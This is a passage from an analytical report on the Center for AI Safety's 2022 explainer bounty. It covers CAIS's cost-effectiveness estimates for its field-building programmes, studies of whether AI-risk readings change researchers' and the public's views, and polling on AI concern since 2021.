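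No public list of winners is known. CAIS had said it would notify winners by email or private message, so some may have mentioned an award on their own websites or CVs. The notes at the top of the four declared entries still describe them only as submissions. It is not known whether any of them won, including the one that received an organiser's advice.

According to a footnote in the call, all winners have been notified and anyone who has not heard did not win. The footnote is about the prizes for the earlier arguments competition, but it is easy to misread as part of the bounty's terms because it appears below them.

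If Zhang's account is accurate, CAIS made more than one award, and the rules allowed up to ten full bounties. Some of the awards could have been the small prizes for people who found existing material. CAIS had promised to edit the post if the money ran out early, and neither copy has such a notice. This suggests that CAIS had not given out all ten bounties before the deadline, but if CAIS forgot to publish the results, it could also have forgotten to update the post.

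In its call, CAIS distinguished the bounty from the AI Safety Distillation Contest, a narrower contest also held in 2022. Aris Richardson published that contest's results and a recap on the EA Forum at about the time the bounty opened. A similar post from CAIS would have been especially useful because its standard was so loose, and readers would have learned more about that standard from a few winning pieces than from the definitions.

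## The bounty's place in CAIS's work, and the evidence that explainers help

The bounty was a small part of CAIS's effort to make most ML researchers familiar with the arguments for AI risk and to draw a significant share of them into safety work. Oliver Zhang, posting as Oliver Z, set out this aim in a hiring notice. He wrote that CAIS pursued it through its own experiments and through field-building, meaning courses, workshops, competitions and fellowships that bring more people into a research field. An explainer can directly help familiarize researchers with the arguments, but drawing them into safety work depends on what they do after reading it.

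### How the pieces fit together

Thomas Woodside, posting as ThomasW, described how he saw CAIS's work in a comment correcting someone else's overview of the organisation. He had worked there full time since it began, but nobody else at CAIS had reviewed his description, and he did not know how much Dan Hendrycks liked it.

Woodside divided research into three kinds. The first is working out what the problem is, since many safety problems are still vague. He thought philosophers do this well. The second is turning the idea into something researchers can test, such as a benchmark, a standard task for scoring different systems. The third is making many small improvements to the initial methods. Woodside thought the ML community was the obvious group for this because it had already shown how good it was at improving AI capabilities. CAIS would be the "glue" between the three.

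He did not mention explainers. They probably matter most at the last stage, since a researcher who could work on hundreds of benchmarks needs a reason to pick one about safety. But prize money and an interesting technical problem also give researchers a reason, even those who have no opinion about extinction. On Woodside's account, then, CAIS might get a lot of useful research without persuading most of the field.

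The other programmes that CAIS ran or announced around 2022 fit his scheme more neatly:

- ML Safety Scholars was a summer course that taught undergraduates about safety research.
- Introduction to ML Safety was a later course that replaced it.
- A workshop at NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, gave awards to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers.
- Benchmark prizes rewarded ideas for new safety tests, and in April 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a larger contest of this kind, SafeBench, with $250,000 in prizes.
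- The Philosophy Fellowship recruited philosophers to study basic conceptual problems in AI risk.

CAIS can count the participants in most of these programmes and contact them later, but it would usually not know who had read a public essay. This makes explainers hard to compare with the other programmes.

### Counting research years

CAIS commissioned a model to compare its field-building programmes. The results appeared in July 2023 in two analyses, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*.

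The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work (50 weeks of 40 hours) done now by a research scientist of average ability for the ML community, working at peak productivity. The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make systems hard to fool with doctored inputs. CAIS rated work on trojans, hidden flaws that someone plants in a model, as ten times as relevant.

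For each participant, the analysts calculated

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

over a 60-year career. Scientist-equivalence is the value of a person's role compared with a research scientist's: a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. The analysts did the sum twice, with and without the programme, and took the difference as the benefit.

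For ML Safety Scholars, for example, the analysts gave the program a budget of $330,000 and started with crude assumptions. They assumed that each student has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, who would start work in two years and spend the next 58 on adversarial robustness. They also assumed that without the course, the student would do nothing relevant to safety. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student and 64 in total, which implies about 55 students.

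They then replaced the 2 percent with estimates of how many students would get into good PhD programmes and find research jobs, and the total rose to 90. Adjusting for ability and the topics students would choose raised it to 340. Finally, they allowed for changes in productivity, people leaving AI, and a view that research loses 20 percent of its value with each year of delay. The total fell to 6.4, or 19 QARYs per million dollars.

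Most undergraduates do their research many years later, so the discount greatly reduces its estimated value. At a 20 percent annual discount, a year of research that starts eight years from now counts for about a sixth of a year today. The analysts defended the discount by arguing that early researchers have more influence on a young field. They acknowledged that others think the best safety work has to wait for more advanced systems. If so, the students' later research would be worth much more.

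| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize contest) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event looks about 1,500 times as cost-effective as the summer course. It cost roughly $15 per person and attracted professors, and the analysts assumed it would very slightly change what attendees worked on for years. The event had no benefit if it didn't change their work at all.

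The analysts acknowledged this kind of problem, calling their assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone" and writing that most came second-hand after a short moment of thought. When a reader asked where the workshop's numbers came from, Zhang, posting as ozhang, gave an example. Practitioners who had run such events guessed that even without the workshop, about 3 percent of the papers would have been on topics 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, 30 percent on topics ten times as relevant, and so on. Zhang reported an average relevance of 3.41, but the shares he listed average about 6.3, so the script he linked presumably makes further adjustments. He called the process far from perfect and said CAIS would prefer to survey participants before and after. The reader still could not tell why the practitioners believed what they did.

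Neither analysis covers public materials. The unit also counts only technical research, so it would have left out much of what the bounty was for, such as explainers that convince members of Congress.

To match ML Safety Scholars per dollar, the $20,000 bounty would need to produce 0.38 QARYs. One average scientist could supply that by leaving an irrelevant topic for adversarial robustness for less than five months. Matching the Trojan Detection Challenge would take 7.8 QARYs, or a little over nine months of that scientist's time on a topic rated ten times as relevant. These figures leave out the time staff spent on judging, but the required effect is small. By CAIS's own measure, the bounty was decent value if ten explainers together moved one researcher to a relevant topic for a year.

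### Do explainers persuade anyone?

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) is the most relevant study of ML researchers, but it came out on 28 December 2022, three days before the bounty closed and too late to help entrants. It sampled at random from researchers who had published at three leading ML conferences in 2021. About 28 researchers read or watched eight introductory pieces, most about half an hour long, and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

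The researchers preferred technical pieces by other ML researchers. They rated a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest, followed by a talk by Vael Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman for people who work on language models. They rated an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith lowest, although both were popular among effective altruists. They complained about philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted more empirical evidence. The low rating of Carlsmith's talk is awkward for CAIS because Woodside had recommended Carlsmith's report to one entrant.

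The exact ranking means little, because this was a pilot in which everyone received the pieces in the same order and could see who had written them. Steinhardt's piece averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's averaged 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time. The broad preference for technical writing is more believable and is consistent with the complaints.

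A bigger limitation is that Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. One commenter noticed that the best-liked pieces tended to be less direct about existential risk, so a writer could please ML researchers by leaving out the topic CAIS most wanted them to consider.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether short readings changed people's views on AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field surveyed 111 people with ML experience and randomly gave each one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary *WIRED* article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Participants rated nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs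 if they behave badly", before and after reading.

Concern rose slightly, but not enough for Field to rule out chance, and the warnings did no better than the *WIRED* article. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so he could have missed a modest effect. If a five-minute excerpt had a large effect on experts, though, he would probably have detected it.

Field's other results are more encouraging for CAIS. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 63 percent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind CAIS's power-seeking topic. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, which an explainer could fix. That may be right, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about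 AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

Members of the public seem easier to persuade. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views of it, and found that it made little difference. But they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on severe risks. One was probably a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Woodside, which would make this a test of CAIS's own writing.

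After reading the packet, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the change in views on society was very strong. The drop in confidence is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The results were inconclusive on whether people's views changed about humans losing control of AI, the topic closest to CAIS's concerns. The researchers questioned everyone straight after the reading, so it is unknown how long the changes lasted.

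A live event had a similar effect on newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50 to 70 percent. Respondents chose from wide ranges, which exaggerates the jump in the median, and the mean rose by only 6 points.

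Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. The difference between the two groups is harder to dismiss because both heard the same talk, but ten experts is a very small sample.

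Longer conversations may work better on researchers. Gates had earlier interviewed 97 of them about AI risk, and in a follow-up five or six months later, 51 percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. This effect was self-reported, and it may not extend to essays, which cannot answer a particular researcher's objection as a personal conversation can. An encouraging anecdote comes from a writer who circulated a long introduction among colleagues in 2023, reportedly at Meta, and wrote that some of them said it had convinced them to switch to alignment work. The writer gave no count of the readers who did not switch.

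A common criticism of this kind of outreach, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, looks weaker than it did in 2022. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. Governments and funders could still be distracted even if individual readers are not, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

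Overall, a text can change what newcomers think, at least for an hour. There is much less evidence that it can do the same for ML researchers, whom CAIS most wanted to reach, and none of these studies checked whether people later took up safety work.

### Did the Overton window move?

People can now discuss AI risk in places where it would have sounded odd in 2022. CAIS's most visible contribution to this change was a one-sentence statement in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

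At 22 words, the statement would have met the length limit for one-liners in the arguments competition. It contains no argument, and its force came from the people who signed it. ThomasW wrote that CAIS published only signatures above a certain bar to give the letter more authority, and that staff checked work email addresses and were still finding possible fakes. If the Overton window depends on what respectable people are willing to say, a list of respectable people would move it more directly than an explainer. The list may also make an explainer easier to write, since the writer no longer has to begin by showing that serious people hold the view.

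CAIS also began a newsletter in 2023, which had reached its 28th issue by that December and its 42nd by October 2024. Much of it covered legislation, company news and military uses of AI. In 2025 Zhang was handling corrections to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about deterring the development of superintelligent AI. These subjects concern policymakers at least as much as ML researchers. The newsletter also gave CAIS a steady supply of short public writing that didn't depend on outside submissions.

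Public opinion did change while this was going on. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) includes answers since 2021 to a question about how the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans feel:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
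| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came in less than eight months, mostly from people who had been in the middle. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the second of these surveys, and the following months brought GPT-4, heavy press coverage and the CAIS statement. A few forum essays are very unlikely to have caused a 14-point change in national opinion. The statement is a more likely cause, but it came towards the end of the period, and Pew had no survey just before it that would separate its effect from ChatGPT's.

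The question also measures concern about extinction poorly, because someone who dislikes chatbots in customer service would give the same answer as someone who fears a takeover. Polls that asked whether people agreed with CAIS's sentence measure that concern better. In July 2023, 70 percent of US voters agreed with it, as did roughly 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Nobody seems to have asked this before CAIS published the sentence, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

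More recent polls find wide support for caution. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent gave that answer in February 2026, while 2 percent said too slowly. An October poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, had a similar result (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the figures as 64 percent too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

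That last figure is close to what CAIS hoped for in 2022, when the worry was that people would not take AI risks seriously. But almost as many wanted the government to protect workers, and concern about jobs may explain much of the unease about speed. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. AI has also changed enormously since the bounty, and Ortutay and Sanders report that even the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Explainers may have helped some people express a worry they already had, but a poll cannot show this.

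In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent, about the same as in the 2016 survey that one contest entry quoted. The questions were worded differently, but the typical estimate does not seem to have changed much, even though far more researchers were now willing to sign a warning.

Experts also haven't settled on one danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose three top concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation. CAIS's eight topics included weaponization and eroded epistemics, so its broad list still matches experts' concerns fairly well. An explainer that covered only runaway AI would have left out several of experts'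 current top concerns.

Polls this broad could not isolate the effect of ten essays, but a small experiment might have. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50. At that rate, paying 100 readers to test a winning explainer would have cost $1,650, less than a single bounty.
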